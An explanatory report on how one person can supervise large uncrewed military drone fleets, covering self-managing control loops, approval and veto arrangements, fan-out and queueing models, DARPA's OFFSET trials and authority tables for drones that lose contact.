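# How large military fleets manage themselves and handle failures when one person supervises many devices

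## Military fleets in which one person supervises many machines

Armed forces are buying uncrewed machines (drones, boats, ground vehicles, sensors) faster than they can train people to run them, and several are now trying to put many machines under one person. Together, these machines are a fleet. If they also coordinate among themselves and the person commands them as a group, the fleet is a swarm. The person, called the supervisor, sets goals and deals with whatever the machines pass on. Each item passed on is a request, such as one about a low battery, a dead camera, or a vehicle that the software cannot identify.

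A supervisor can check each of three drones every minute or so but cannot do the same for a hundred. In a fleet that large, the machines have to handle most of their own faults, repairs and routine decisions.

At present, it usually takes several people to run one drone. Even the smallest can take up to six people to control and maintain, unless it flies a pre-programmed path, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 Economist article carried by The Straits Times. At six people each, 100 drones would need 600 people. Planners would like one person to control many drones. But claims about "one operator" cover only part of the crew, because the figure of six includes maintenance as well as control. Software that lets one person direct 100 drones doesn't charge their batteries or carry them to the launch site.

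Militaries are under pressure to have each person supervise many machines because they are fielding so many. Ukraine makes or buys more than 5 million drones a year, as its deputy defence minister confirmed in Military Times' *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war* (2026), and it faces an enemy with more people. The Pentagon has requested $53.6 billion for autonomous drone platforms and has moved most of its drone programmes, including swarming software, into a single office, according to Defense News' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that the office sent more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 uncrewed vessels to US Central Command during 2026. Some of these machines, such as one-way drones on fixed routes,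 need very little supervision, but where machines need human decisions in flight, the number of people available limits how many a military can use.

### What the current programmes have shown

The Pentagon's most direct attempt to reverse the ratio of operators to machines is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch instructions into tasks for a mixed fleet. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, opened a contest for it on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on cheap mass-produced drones. The contest offers up to $100 million in awards and consists of increasingly hard sprints, with any firm that fails one eliminated, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). The Decoder's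 *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes five planned phases over six months, from writing software to real-world tests.

Ten months later, on 19 November 2026, the department announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish results when the contest ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators had tested the entries live and considered whether each one reduced the operator's workload. The department gave no fleet size or performance figures. The Orchestrator is good evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but there is very little evidence so far that anyone can build it.

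The British Army's trial is smaller and better documented. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) reported in September 2026 that soldiers had completed eight weeks of experiments flying a swarm of eight drones in realistic conditions, with more trials planned for 2026 and 2027. BlueBear, a Saab company, and a consortium led by Applied Intuition supplied competing versions. The trial shows that a group of drones can take collective commands, but Dstl did not state how many operators ran the swarm, so the number of drones per operator is unknown. In an allied exercise of similar size on Salisbury Plain in June, British, American and Australian troops launched up to six drones at once, according to Mediafax's *Noul război*.

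Ukrainian units already use group control at the front on a small scale. With Pasika, a system from the Lviv firm Sine Engineering, attack drones fly themselves to an area and circle there until the operator gives them targets. In The Straits Times, a National Guard operator called it highly effective against massed Russian assaults but gave no figures. Another Ukrainian system carries supplies. According to the defence ministry, as reported in UNN's *Group control of drones has allowed the delivery of supplies* in November 2026, its drones take off one after another. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plots a route for each drone so that none collide. The drones navigate there by a protected radio link instead of GPS. All of them appear on one screen, where the operator switches between them with a click and takes manual control only for the last minutes of each flight.

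The ministry reported that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of adopting the system. It did not publish the starting figure or the number of drones per operator, and extra drones that month could also explain the increase. The manual last phase also limits how many deliveries each operator can make. If that phase takes three minutes (an illustrative figure), one operator can finish at most 20 deliveries an hour, however many drones are in the air.

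Manufacturers claim more than this. The Ukrainian firm Swarmer reportedly had its first combat success in September 2025, when one operator supervised a scout drone and two bombers. According to The Straits Times, the company says it has since tested swarms of up to 25 drones. According to Mediafax, Lockheed Martin says its formation of defensive drones kept working in a September demonstration while some of them had temporarily lost their connection. Both claims may well be true, but neither company's account includes an independent test.

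Large numbers in the air are weaker evidence than they look. Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes in March 2026 with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, but a mass attack can have one pilot per drone. Light shows have the opposite flaw: few people, many drones, and, as TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* points out, pre-programmed routes and central control that would not hold up under electronic attack. Some Ukrainian analysts cited by The Straits Times put mature swarms of even tens of drones two or three years away, mainly because the radio networks through which drones share data are hard to scale up. (The Pentagon's research agency DARPA has run larger swarm exercises, which belong with the question of how many devices one person can supervise.)

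### Why a control room is not enough

A civilian company with 100 delivery drones could solve much of this with a control room. Each drone would send its data to a central site, where specialists and powerful computers would spot problems and send back corrections. *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things* (2018), by Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory, is the best-known account of why this approach fails in war. It describes a battlefield full of networked sensors, vehicles, munitions and software, which Kott called the Internet of Battle Things. He thought an army brigade might have several orders of magnitude more connected devices than today, and that the city around it could hold a million per square kilometre.

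His case rests on a few operating constraints. Contact between a device and the rest of the force is intermittent and sometimes absent, because the enemy jams radio links and a unit may have to keep radio silence, since any transmission can give away its position. Experts are scarce at the front, and the soldiers near a device seldom have the skill or the time to look after its software.

Each device has little electrical power and a small processor. Civilian devices with these limits usually send hard calculations to a distant data centre, but that requires the radio link that the enemy is attacking.

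An enemy can also deceive a fleet's machines through their messages and sensors. A message from a friendly drone may be wrong by accident, or because enemy malware on that drone has inserted a falsehood. *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (Kott and Stump, 2019) cites experiments in which researchers altered images so that a trained recognition system misread them. The attacker needed no inside knowledge of the system, and the alterations were very hard to detect in isolation. Kott and Stump propose checking one kind of data against another, but this uses more of a small device's limited computing power.

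Kott calls central management infeasible for cyber defence specifically, and proposes instead a cyber-defence agent, which is software that runs on the device and fights intrusions there. Extending his conclusion to batteries, cameras and navigation is an inference, but it seems fair because a jammed link blocks a battery warning just as it blocks a malware alert. The inference is weaker when a fault is slow or harmless, since the drone can wait ten minutes for the link to return and a human to respond. Kott's constraints also conflict, because jamming and the lack of experts require the device to do more itself, while its weak processor and small battery limit how much it can do.

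The argument is conceptual and untested by experiment. Kott's 2018 account of the limits of machine learning is now dated, but the constraints are much less so. Contested radio spectrum, narrow bandwidth and onboard processing were still at the top of TechRadar's 2026 list of obstacles.

### Self-management and the control loop

In an invented example, one supervisor has 100 small reconnaissance drones that watch roads across a rural district. The drones are identical and run the same software. They carry cameras but no weapons, which keeps questions of upkeep separate from questions about the use of force. Each drone can reach its neighbours by radio and can usually reach the supervisor's station too. If the supervisor spent an entire hour looking at the drones in turn, each would get 36 seconds.

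Suppose a battery in one drone starts to fail. The drone is 12 minutes' flight from base, and its display shows 25 minutes of charge. In a control-room design, the drone reports the falling voltage, and someone has to notice the report, work out what it means and send an order. The supervisor may be looking at another drone, or the link may be down.

The alternative is self-management: the drone configures, repairs, tunes and protects itself within limits that people have set. The idea comes from ordinary business computing. In 2001 IBM proposed what it called autonomic computing, after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. Its worry was that computer systems were becoming too complicated for the available supply of skilled administrators, which is Kott's scarcity of experts in a much more comfortable setting. IBM's design gives each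 managed component a control loop with four steps, all of which draw on a shared store of knowledge. For the failing battery they go like this:

1. **Monitor.** The drone reads the voltage, current and temperature of its battery every second.
2. **Analyse.** It compares the readings with a stored model of a healthy battery. One cell is losing voltage far too fast, and the estimate of remaining flight time drops from 25 minutes to 10.
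3. **Plan.** The supervisor's standing limits require a reserve of 3 minutes, which leaves 7. Base, at 12 minutes, is out of reach. A landing site on the approved list is 4 minutes away, so the drone picks that.
4. **Execute.** The drone turns, lands, shuts down everything except a locator beacon, and sends a message if the link allows.

The loop then repeats. If a headwind slows the drone on the way, the next round of monitoring detects the delay, and the next plan may switch to a nearer field. The supervisor need not be involved at any point, but the whole sequence relies on decisions people made when they chose the 3-minute reserve, approved the landing sites and built the battery model.

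The loop can also go wrong because of those human choices. A faulty voltage sensor would make the drone abandon its post even though its battery was fine. If the approved list is a month old, the enemy may now hold the landing site. IBM could assume mains power, a trusted network and an engineer who would eventually turn up. A drone has none of these, so the four steps can be used on the battlefield, but with less confidence than IBM had in them.

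### Approval, veto and goals

Even when a fleet manages itself, its designers must decide how much say the supervisor keeps over any particular decision, and they have three broad options. Suppose one of the 100 drones sees a convoy leave the drone's assigned area, and its software proposes to follow.

When a supervisor must approve each action, an arrangement often called "human in the loop", the drone sends a request and acts only if the supervisor agrees. Applied Intuition tested its British swarm this way. Eight quadcopters took off by themselves and tracked targets that imitated an armoured column, but made their simulated bombing run only after a human operator gave permission, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Україна допомогла Британії створити перший бойовий рій дронів на штучному інтелекті*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Telegraph.

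Under supervision with a veto, or "human on the loop", the drone alerts the supervisor that it will follow the convoy in, say, 30 seconds, and does so unless the supervisor objects. This saves a great deal of attention when most proposals are sensible. But silence counts as consent, even if the supervisor is busy with another drone or never received the warning.

In the third arrangement, the supervisor sets goals and limits beforehand, and the drone decides for itself how to act within them. For instance, it may be told to track convoys up to 5 kilometres outside the area but keep away from the village. The Orchestrator is meant to work this way. The Defense Innovation Unit reported that Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then head of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language.

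The three arrangements differ most when a drone loses contact with its supervisor. The drone that needs approval stays where it is, and the convoy gets away. The drone under a veto goes ahead with nobody able to stop it, unless its designers have programmed it not to proceed without contact. A veto that works only in good radio conditions is therefore a much weaker safeguard than it sounds. The drone with goals carries on as before. Kott wanted a human controller to be able to observe, direct and modify everything his software agents did, but conceded in the same passage that such control would often be impossible.

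A different weakness of goal-setting is that a mistake at the start reaches every machine. If the software misreads "keep away from the village" as applying to one village out of three, all 100 drones may fly over the other two. Several defence officials with a related worry about the Orchestrator told Bloomberg, according to The Decoder, that generative AI should only translate commands and should not control how the drones behave. That limit helps, but a wrong translation can still send the fleet to the wrong place.

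A designer can use more than one form of control in the same fleet. The Ukrainian supply drones fly to a goal and then come under direct manual control for the last few minutes. In the 100-drone fleet, a drone could make an emergency landing on goals alone, while the supervisor could veto following a convoy out of the area and could be required to approve every crossing of an international border. Moving a decision from goals to veto, or from veto to approval, takes more of the supervisor's 36 seconds.

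## Working out how many devices one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of devices one person can supervise without performance falling. The standard way to estimate it is a formula from Olsen and Goodrich's 2003 paper, *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, based on how long a robot can work alone and how long a person takes to help it.

### The fan-out formula

Their simplest example is a robot that drives in whatever direction a person gives it until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is how long it works before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. The interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. The formula is:

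fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for 10 minutes before it needs attention, and each interaction takes 30 seconds. (These figures, like all those for the 100-drone fleet, are illustrative.) The supervisor has time to help 20 other drones before the first needs attention again, so the fan-out is 20 + 1, or 21.

Doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise this to 41, but improving one can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes orders in formal logic and then works unaided for a long time. Writing the orders could take so long that the user would be worse off. A designer could also lengthen the neglect time by slowing the robot down, so that it takes longer to reach an obstacle, but this doesn't help if the robot needs to get somewhere quickly.

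Neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. Olsen and Goodrich's robot needs help more often where obstacles are denser, and an enemy can presumably have the same effect. If a drone can fly alone for 10 minutes over quiet countryside but only 2 minutes under jamming, its fan-out drops from 21 to 5. A fleet staffed for quiet conditions would then have far too few supervisors during an attack.

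The number of drones one person can supervise also depends on how long the supervisor thinks a drone can cope alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), a robotics conference paper, separates this estimate from the robot's real ability. A nervous supervisor who checks each drone every 5 minutes, when it could safely fly for 10, can handle 11 drones instead of 21. One who trusts the drones too much leaves them stuck without help. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated what people achieved. The paper's own model predicts a larger shortfall as the gap between the supervisor's estimate and the robot's ability grows.

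Even with perfect judgement, a supervisor could handle 21 drones only under ideal conditions. The supervisor would be busy every second, because 21 interactions of 30 seconds fill the whole cycle of 10 and a half minutes, and the drones would have to need help strictly in turn. The formula leaves out two drones failing at once, the queue that follows, and the time a person takes to remember what a drone was doing. Olsen and Goodrich knew the formula was idealised, and expected interactions to take longer as the number of robots rose, because the person has more to keep in mind. They also noted that robots can run out of useful work, or get in each other's way, before the person is overloaded.

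Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the missing time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If the total waiting time is 90 seconds, the fan-out in the example falls from 21 to 6.

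Cummings and Mitchell estimated these delays in a simulator where each person supervised four aircraft attacking air defences. Including the delays cut the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, and the largest part of the delay came from people failing to notice problems. Giving the software more authority helped, but even when the person had only a veto, which should have shortened the queues, the prediction was still 36% lower than with no waiting. Cuts of 67% and 36% would reduce 21 drones to about 7 and 13. But nobody in the experiment supervised more than four aircraft, and Cummings and Mitchell offered their formula as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not as a forecast.

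### The supervisor as a queue

The waiting time depends on how often requests arrive and how long each one takes. The simplest way to calculate it is to treat the supervisor as a clerk at a counter. Requests arrive at random, handling times vary around an average, and the supervisor takes requests in order. Engineers call this an M/M/1 queue. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, NASA, 2025) uses the same model for a pilot who handles the radio calls of several air taxis.

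Suppose each of the 100 reconnaissance drones sends a request every two hours on average, and the supervisor needs an average of one minute to deal with it. That makes 50 requests an hour, or 50 minutes of work, so the supervisor is busy 83% of the time. The average wait before the supervisor starts on a request is:

average wait = handling time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

Here the wait is 1 minute × 0.83 ÷ 0.17, or 5 minutes. Requests wait this long even though the supervisor is free for 10 minutes of every hour, because they arrive in clumps and the supervisor can't save up quiet minutes for when several come at once.

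| Fleet (illustrative) | Requests per hour | Supervisor busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 drones | 40 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 100 drones | 50 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 110 drones | 55 | 92% | 11 minutes |
| 119 drones | 59.5 | 99% | about 2 hours |
| 120 drones | 60 | 100% | grows without limit |
| 100 drones that settle 80% of requests themselves | 10 | 17% | 12 seconds |

With the same inputs, the original fan-out formula gives 121 drones, but the table shows that a fleet becomes unmanageable well before that. According to Cummings and Mitchell, several studies have found that people perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time, and the person supervising this fleet passes 70% at 84 drones.

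The queue keeps growing at 120 drones only if a drone continues to send new requests while an old one waits. If each drone instead sent nothing more until it had an answer, the average wait at 100 drones would be about three and a half minutes, and at 120 the queue would settle at around eight drones. Which is more realistic depends on the fault, because a drone with a dead camera may have nothing more to report, while one with a failing navigation system may have plenty.

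A small increase in handling time can overload a supervisor who is already near the limit. If the supervisor needs an extra 15 seconds per request to recall what the drone was doing, 50 requests take 62.5 minutes, and the supervisor of 100 drones can no longer keep up. False alarms from fault detectors would have a similar effect by adding requests.

Some requests also wait much longer than the average. With 100 drones, about one in six waits more than 10 minutes. The drone with the failing battery had only 3 minutes to spare after allowing for its reserve and the flight to the nearest landing site. If it had asked the supervisor what to do, the answer would have come too late about 60% of the time, which is a strong reason to let the drone decide for itself.

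Letting the drones settle 80% of requests cuts the average wait to 12 seconds, by far the largest improvement in the table. That figure is probably too optimistic, because the drones will settle the easy requests and leave the hard ones. Suppose easy requests take 30 seconds each and hard ones take 3 minutes, so that the average is still one minute. The 10 hard requests left each hour would then keep the supervisor busy half the time, and the average wait would be 3 minutes. That is still a big improvement, but much smaller than the one in the table.

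Letting drones handle routine faults themselves also does little to help when many fail at once in ways they can't fix. If 40 drones fail together and the supervisor deals with them one at a time, at a minute each, the last waits 39 minutes. Meanwhile, the other 60 drones, at their original rate, send 30 requests an hour, so the supervisor needs at least 80 minutes to clear the backlog. Software that grouped the 40 failures as one problem, and let the supervisor answer them with one command, could save most of this time.

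Sorting the queue by urgency is easier than shortening it. If a tenth of the requests are urgent and go to the front, their average wait falls from five minutes to about 55 seconds, while the average for the rest rises to about five and a half minutes. Robots can also decide for themselves whether a problem is worth interrupting the operator. In experiments in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), robots that did this spent up to 68% less time idle than robots that joined a first-come, first-served queue. Both methods rely on the drone to judge correctly how serious its problem is, and a drone with a faulty sensor may well get this wrong.

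### Simulator studies before OFFSET

In most experiments with people, one person could supervise far fewer than 100 devices. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared simulator studies in which one person controlled between 1 and 12 vehicles. In every study, software kept the vehicles stable in flight. People managed four or five vehicles in studies where they had to approve the software's mission decisions and had only some help with navigation. They managed between 8 and 12 in studies where the software carried out its decisions unless they vetoed them, or where it did all the navigation.

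The highest figure, 12, was for Tomahawk missiles. These fly fast and don't come back, so the supervisor has little time to do anything except choose targets. Reconnaissance drones stay in the air, return and go out again, which gives the supervisor far more to do.

More automation did not always help. In one set of experiments with up to four aircraft, people performed better when they approved each action than when they could only veto actions. The studies are also hard to compare, because researchers mostly relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. When Cummings and colleagues modelled performance based on fuel use, missed targets and delays, they found it was best with two to four armed drones and got significantly worse beyond about five.

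All these results are old, and the software has improved since. The more important difference from a modern swarm is that most of the operators supervised separate vehicles, each with its own route and targets. A person who commands vehicles in groups has fewer things to track.

### The final OFFSET exercise

DARPA tested group command on a large scale in its OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. The last exercise ran from 3 to 19 November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Two teams took part, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answered emphatically that one person can. They belonged to the Raytheon team, so they were assessing their own system.

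Raytheon's team had 183 vehicles, according to Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*. There were 44 small ground robots and 139 multirotor drones of four types. All were cheap commercial models, at $750 to $3,900 each. The team had hoped to bring 250. (Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* describes up to 250 vehicles deployed at once, which must include simulated ones.)

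The person in charge, called the swarm commander, worked in an upstairs room with no view of the vehicles. A virtual reality headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, with the vehicles moving through it. The commander used hand controllers to give orders, mostly to groups of vehicles.

To inspect a building, for instance, the commander selected it and chose "Surveil". The software then assigned the nearest suitable drones that were free, four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Each drone plotted its own route, flew there above the rooftops, descended to look, and returned to the launch area. If a drone's battery ran low, another could replace it automatically. The team also wrote mission plans in advance that grouped many such orders into phases, and the commander could start a phase with a single action.

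This explains much of the difference between 12 vehicles and 100. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues at Northrop, 2023) summarises the theory. A person's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots if the robots work independently and the person commands each one. It can grow faster still if the robots have to cooperate closely and the person coordinates them. A group order avoids much of this added effort because the person makes one decision, however many robots carry it out. In one OFFSET shift, the opening plan had eight orders, each for several vehicles. Eight is within the range that people had managed in simulators, though the commander soon had to add many more orders.

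#### How the team measured workload

The researchers collected usable workload data during 12 shifts. The commanders wore chest straps that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and microphones that recorded speech. A meter measured noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm turned these readings into scores for mental, physical, hearing and speech workload, then combined these scores with a value for visual workload to give an overall score out of 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as too little work. About every 10 minutes, a researcher also asked the commanders to rate their workload, stress and fatigue.

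Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 showed overload and none showed too little work. Adams and colleagues give the overload share as 3.2%, but the counts give 3.1%. The estimates came every five seconds, so this is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours.

The share was much higher when the commander was under more pressure. On 16 November, the team tried to launch all 91 of its available real vehicles at once in front of invited visitors, and 16.2% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. Many of the vehicles blocked each other's paths above the crowded launch area. The commander normally waited for the vehicles to resolve this on their own but, with visitors watching, stepped in early with extra orders. According to Brown and Adams, the crowding was so bad because the drones' satellite positioning could be wrong by up to 5 metres, so the team had to space them 5 metres apart,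 and because blocked drones used up their batteries while hovering.

The longest unbroken overload, on 17 November, lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. The radio network had failed, the team had restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was trying to give orders that didn't go through. The number of vehicles had little to do with the overload. Later in that shift, drones began falling out of the sky in strong wind while the commander's display was not updating. Colleagues were asking the commander to bring the drones back, but for several minutes the commander couldn't.

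These episodes fit the queue model, in which workload comes from requests and not directly from the size of the fleet. Saephan and Sadler report that a NASA working group has suggested the same for civil aviation, with workload depending on how many exceptions need a human. But Saephan and Sadler's own cases go no higher than 12 aircraft per pilot, so those cases can't confirm that one person can supervise 100.

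### What OFFSET leaves uncertain

The figure of 100 includes simulated vehicles, and the workload data don't include a case of one person running 100 real machines at once. Because of rain, four of the 12 shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. Leaving those shifts out barely changes the overload share, which becomes 2.9%. On the main outdoor test days, one commander had between 81 and 93 real vehicles available, and simulated ones made up the rest. The team meant to use 118 real vehicles on 17 November, but after the network failures it restarted with 81. The only other shift for which it prepared more than 100 real vehicles had two commanders.

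Northrop's team may have come closer. Taranta and colleagues report that one user controlled 174 real vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, at the same exercise. But this is the developers' own account of a demonstration, which is weaker evidence than a measured trial.

Both of Raytheon's commanders had helped build the system and had been on the project since 2017. They used the interface for 3 to 8 hours a week and could sometimes fix a fault in the display during a mission, which an ordinary soldier couldn't be expected to do. Two experts can show that the job is possible, but not how many people could learn it or how long training would take.

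The exercise is evidence that one person can command a large swarm, but it took a team to run the swarm. People in the launch area swapped the drones' batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes. When DARPA's simulated enemies disabled large numbers of drones, someone walked among them with a Bluetooth device to revive them. Others watched for safety hazards or looked after the network, and the team leader sometimes told the commander what to do next. With 20-minute batteries, keeping 100 drones in the air would take 300 battery changes an hour. Assuming, for illustration, that each change takes one minute, five people would be changing batteries constantly.

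Conditions were easier than combat in some important ways. DARPA marked targets with printed codes that the drones' cameras could easily read. Adams and colleagues accept that real targets would be harder to recognise and might mean more work for the commander. They also designed the system for a commander with a fast, reliable data link, which Kott expected an enemy to attack. The network's own failures gave some idea of the effect of such an attack. When position reports fell half a minute or more behind, one commander said the team was "flying blind". The same commander felt most overloaded when having to pick each vehicle by hand because the software couldn't be trusted to choose. A commander who depends on group orders can therefore end up having to direct drones individually when something goes wrong.

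The true overload share could be higher or lower than 3.2%, because the workload scores were imprecise. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used a fixed average for visual workload, taken from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. The job was probably very visual, and a fixed average would miss any peaks. On the other hand, stress raised the commanders' heart and breathing rates, which made some scores too high. The noise meter also broke down repeatedly, and the team filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings.

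Workload scores also don't measure how well a commander performs. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but a comfortable commander may not have noticed a drone in trouble. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulator, failing to notice problems caused most of the delay. To establish the fan-out, researchers would need to increase the number of vehicles until results stopped improving, as Olsen and Goodrich proposed. The OFFSET workload study didn't do this, and its workload scores don't show how long vehicles waited for help.

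### Sharing requests between supervisors

A military that can't safely give one person 100 drones could have two people share 200. Each request goes to whoever is free, so it waits only when both are busy. In the queue model, sharing cuts the average wait from 5 minutes to about 2 minutes 15 seconds, even though each supervisor has as much work as before. Civil aviation researchers are studying arrangements like this, in which a team of pilots jointly manages a larger number of aircraft.

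The calculation assumes that the supervisors lose no time coordinating. In their team's last OFFSET shift, on 18 November, the two commanders each took half of the team's area. They had 190 vehicles available, 140 of them real, and deployed 110. One commander stayed below the overload threshold throughout and said that sharing had lowered the workload. The other, whose workload the researchers didn't measure, said it had gone up because the two had to keep talking and because it was sometimes unclear whose orders had caused what was happening near the boundary. Network failures left both commanders unable to command the real vehicles for part of the shift, which may account for some of the low workload scores.

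## Setting what a device may do alone and after losing contact

A supervisor who takes several minutes to answer a request can't make every decision for 100 drones, so someone has to choose beforehand which ones the drones will make themselves. An authority table is one practical tool for this. It has a row for each action a drone might take and a column for each state of the radio link. Each cell holds a rule: the drone needs approval, must give the supervisor time to object, may go ahead, or may not take the action.

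A table of permitted actions is much easier to check than an instruction such as "keep a human in control". On a test range, an assessor can cut a drone's link, drain its battery and see whether it does only what the table allows.

### Four questions about each action

To fill in the table, the designer needs to know, for each action, how much time there is to decide, whether the action can be undone, whom it could harm, and whether the drone has the information it needs.

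Time comes first because it can rule the supervisor out. The average response time is the wrong figure to use, because many answers take longer. In the queue model for 100 drones, an answer takes 6 minutes on average, including handling, but 95% of answers arrive only within 18 minutes. If a tenth of requests are urgent and go to the front of the queue, 95% of those get an answer within about 5 minutes. That gives the designer some rough cut-offs:

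- With more than 18 minutes to decide, the drone can ask and wait.
- With 5 to 18 minutes, it can ask, but must mark the request as urgent.
- With less than 5 minutes, the drone must decide for itself, or the designer must rule the action out.

These cut-offs depend on the illustrative workload of 50 requests an hour, and they would be longer if requests came in faster. The 95% is also a choice, and 80% might be enough if a late answer only means some missing footage.

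An action that the supervisor can reverse needs less scrutiny beforehand, and a designer can sometimes make an action reversible. For example, a drone that lands in the wrong place might erase the code that unlocks its stored images, so that nobody who finds it can view them. If the supervisor's station has a copy of the code, the unit can still view the images once it recovers the drone.

Harm can come from doing nothing as well as from acting. Kott considered both risks for cyber-defence agents, which may need to delete software they classify as malware. He would let an agent do this only on the computer it runs on, and only under rules of engagement. He accepted that the agent might break a friendly computer, but thought commanders had to weigh this against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

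A supervisor may know things that a drone's camera can't show, such as that another unit is already watching the convoy in view, or that a friendly helicopter is about to use the same airspace. If the supervisor has no more information than the drone, sending a request only adds delay.

Here are the answers for six actions of the example fleet. All the times are illustrative.

| Action | Time to decide | Reversible? | Who could come to harm? | Does the drone have the information? |
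|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a frozen camera | No fixed limit | Yes | Nobody | Yes |
| Land at an approved site with a failing battery | 3 minutes | Mostly, if someone can collect the drone | People at the site | About the battery, yes; about who is at the site, no |
| Cover the area of a neighbour that has landed | 20 minutes | Yes | Nobody directly, but the drone's own roads get less attention | Only if the neighbour's message arrived |
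| Follow a convoy up to 5 km outside the assigned area | 30 seconds | Yes | Crews of other aircraft | About the convoy, yes; about other aircraft, no |
| Erase radio and image codes after landing at an unapproved site | 2 minutes | Only if the station has copies | Nobody directly, but the unit may lose images | It can't tell whether a friend or an enemy will find it |
| Cross an international border | 5 minutes | No | People on both sides, if the other country responds with force | No; even its position may be wrong |

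A designer has to weigh the answers against each other rather than add them up. Erasing the codes may be irreversible, which is usually a reason to ask a human. But the drone has only about 2 minutes to keep an enemy from capturing working radio codes, which might let the enemy listen to the other 99 drones. Losing some images would do much less harm.

### What silence means

Approval, veto and standing permission (the goals and limits that a supervisor sets beforehand) differ most in what happens when the supervisor doesn't answer.

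If a drone needs approval to act and gets no reply, it does not act. This works well when doing nothing is safe, as at a border, but a drone with a failing battery will crash if it waits too long.

An approval can also arrive too late to be useful. Suppose a drone asks at 14:00 to follow a truck over the border, but a gap in the link delays the answer until 14:12. By then the truck has gone, and the supervisor might no longer approve the flight. Approvals therefore need conditions and an expiry time, such as "follow it if you can still see it, but not after 14:05".

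Under a veto rule, a device may act if the supervisor hasn't objected by the deadline. In the earlier convoy example, the drone gave the supervisor 30 seconds to object. With the illustrative workload, the supervisor wouldn't have opened the warning by then in about three-quarters of cases. Moving the warning to the front of the queue would cut this to about half of cases, which is still far too many. The drone would often be acting on what amounts to standing permission, because the supervisor wouldn't have seen the warning in time to object.

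A 5-minute deadline would solve this, as fewer than 1% of urgent warnings would go unopened. But a convoy at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 4 kilometres in that time, and the drone might lose it. Since following is reversible, the drone could instead start following at once and let the supervisor call it back. The convoy needs 6 minutes to get 5 kilometres past the boundary, and by then the supervisor would have dealt with an urgent request about 98% of the time. At 5 kilometres, the drone would turn back unless it had approval to go further. Acting before approval wouldn't work for crossing a border or dropping a bomb, because calling the drone back doesn't undo the harm.

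A veto also saves less of the supervisor's time than it seems to. Reading every warning properly takes about as much work as approving every request, so most of the saving comes from warnings that nobody reads. I would have designers use a veto only for actions that would be acceptable if nobody reviewed them.

A drone with standing permission doesn't need an answer before it acts, so an operator's silence doesn't affect what it may do. People exercise all their judgement beforehand, when they set the limits on that permission. The limits should cover place, time and circumstances. They also need an expiry time because, as Kott pointed out, priorities and rules of engagement change quickly in battle.

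A limit that suits one drone may not suit the fleet. If every drone may follow a convoy for 5 kilometres, 30 of them might follow the same convoy and leave their own areas unwatched. A cap of, say, 10 drones outside their areas at once would prevent this, but only while the drones can track how many are outside. The supervisor would have to choose the 10 before launch for times when they can't.

### Good, intermittent and lost contact

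To use the right column of the table, a drone has to work out how good its link is. Suppose the station sends a short signal every second and the drone replies. Contact is good if signals get through both ways within 5 seconds, intermittent if there are longer gaps, and lost after 2 minutes without a signal. (These figures are illustrative.)

A link can also fail in only one direction. A drone might deliver its warning but be unable to receive the supervisor's objection. The drone should therefore treat silence as consent only if the station has confirmed that the warning arrived and the drone can still receive the station's signals at the deadline.

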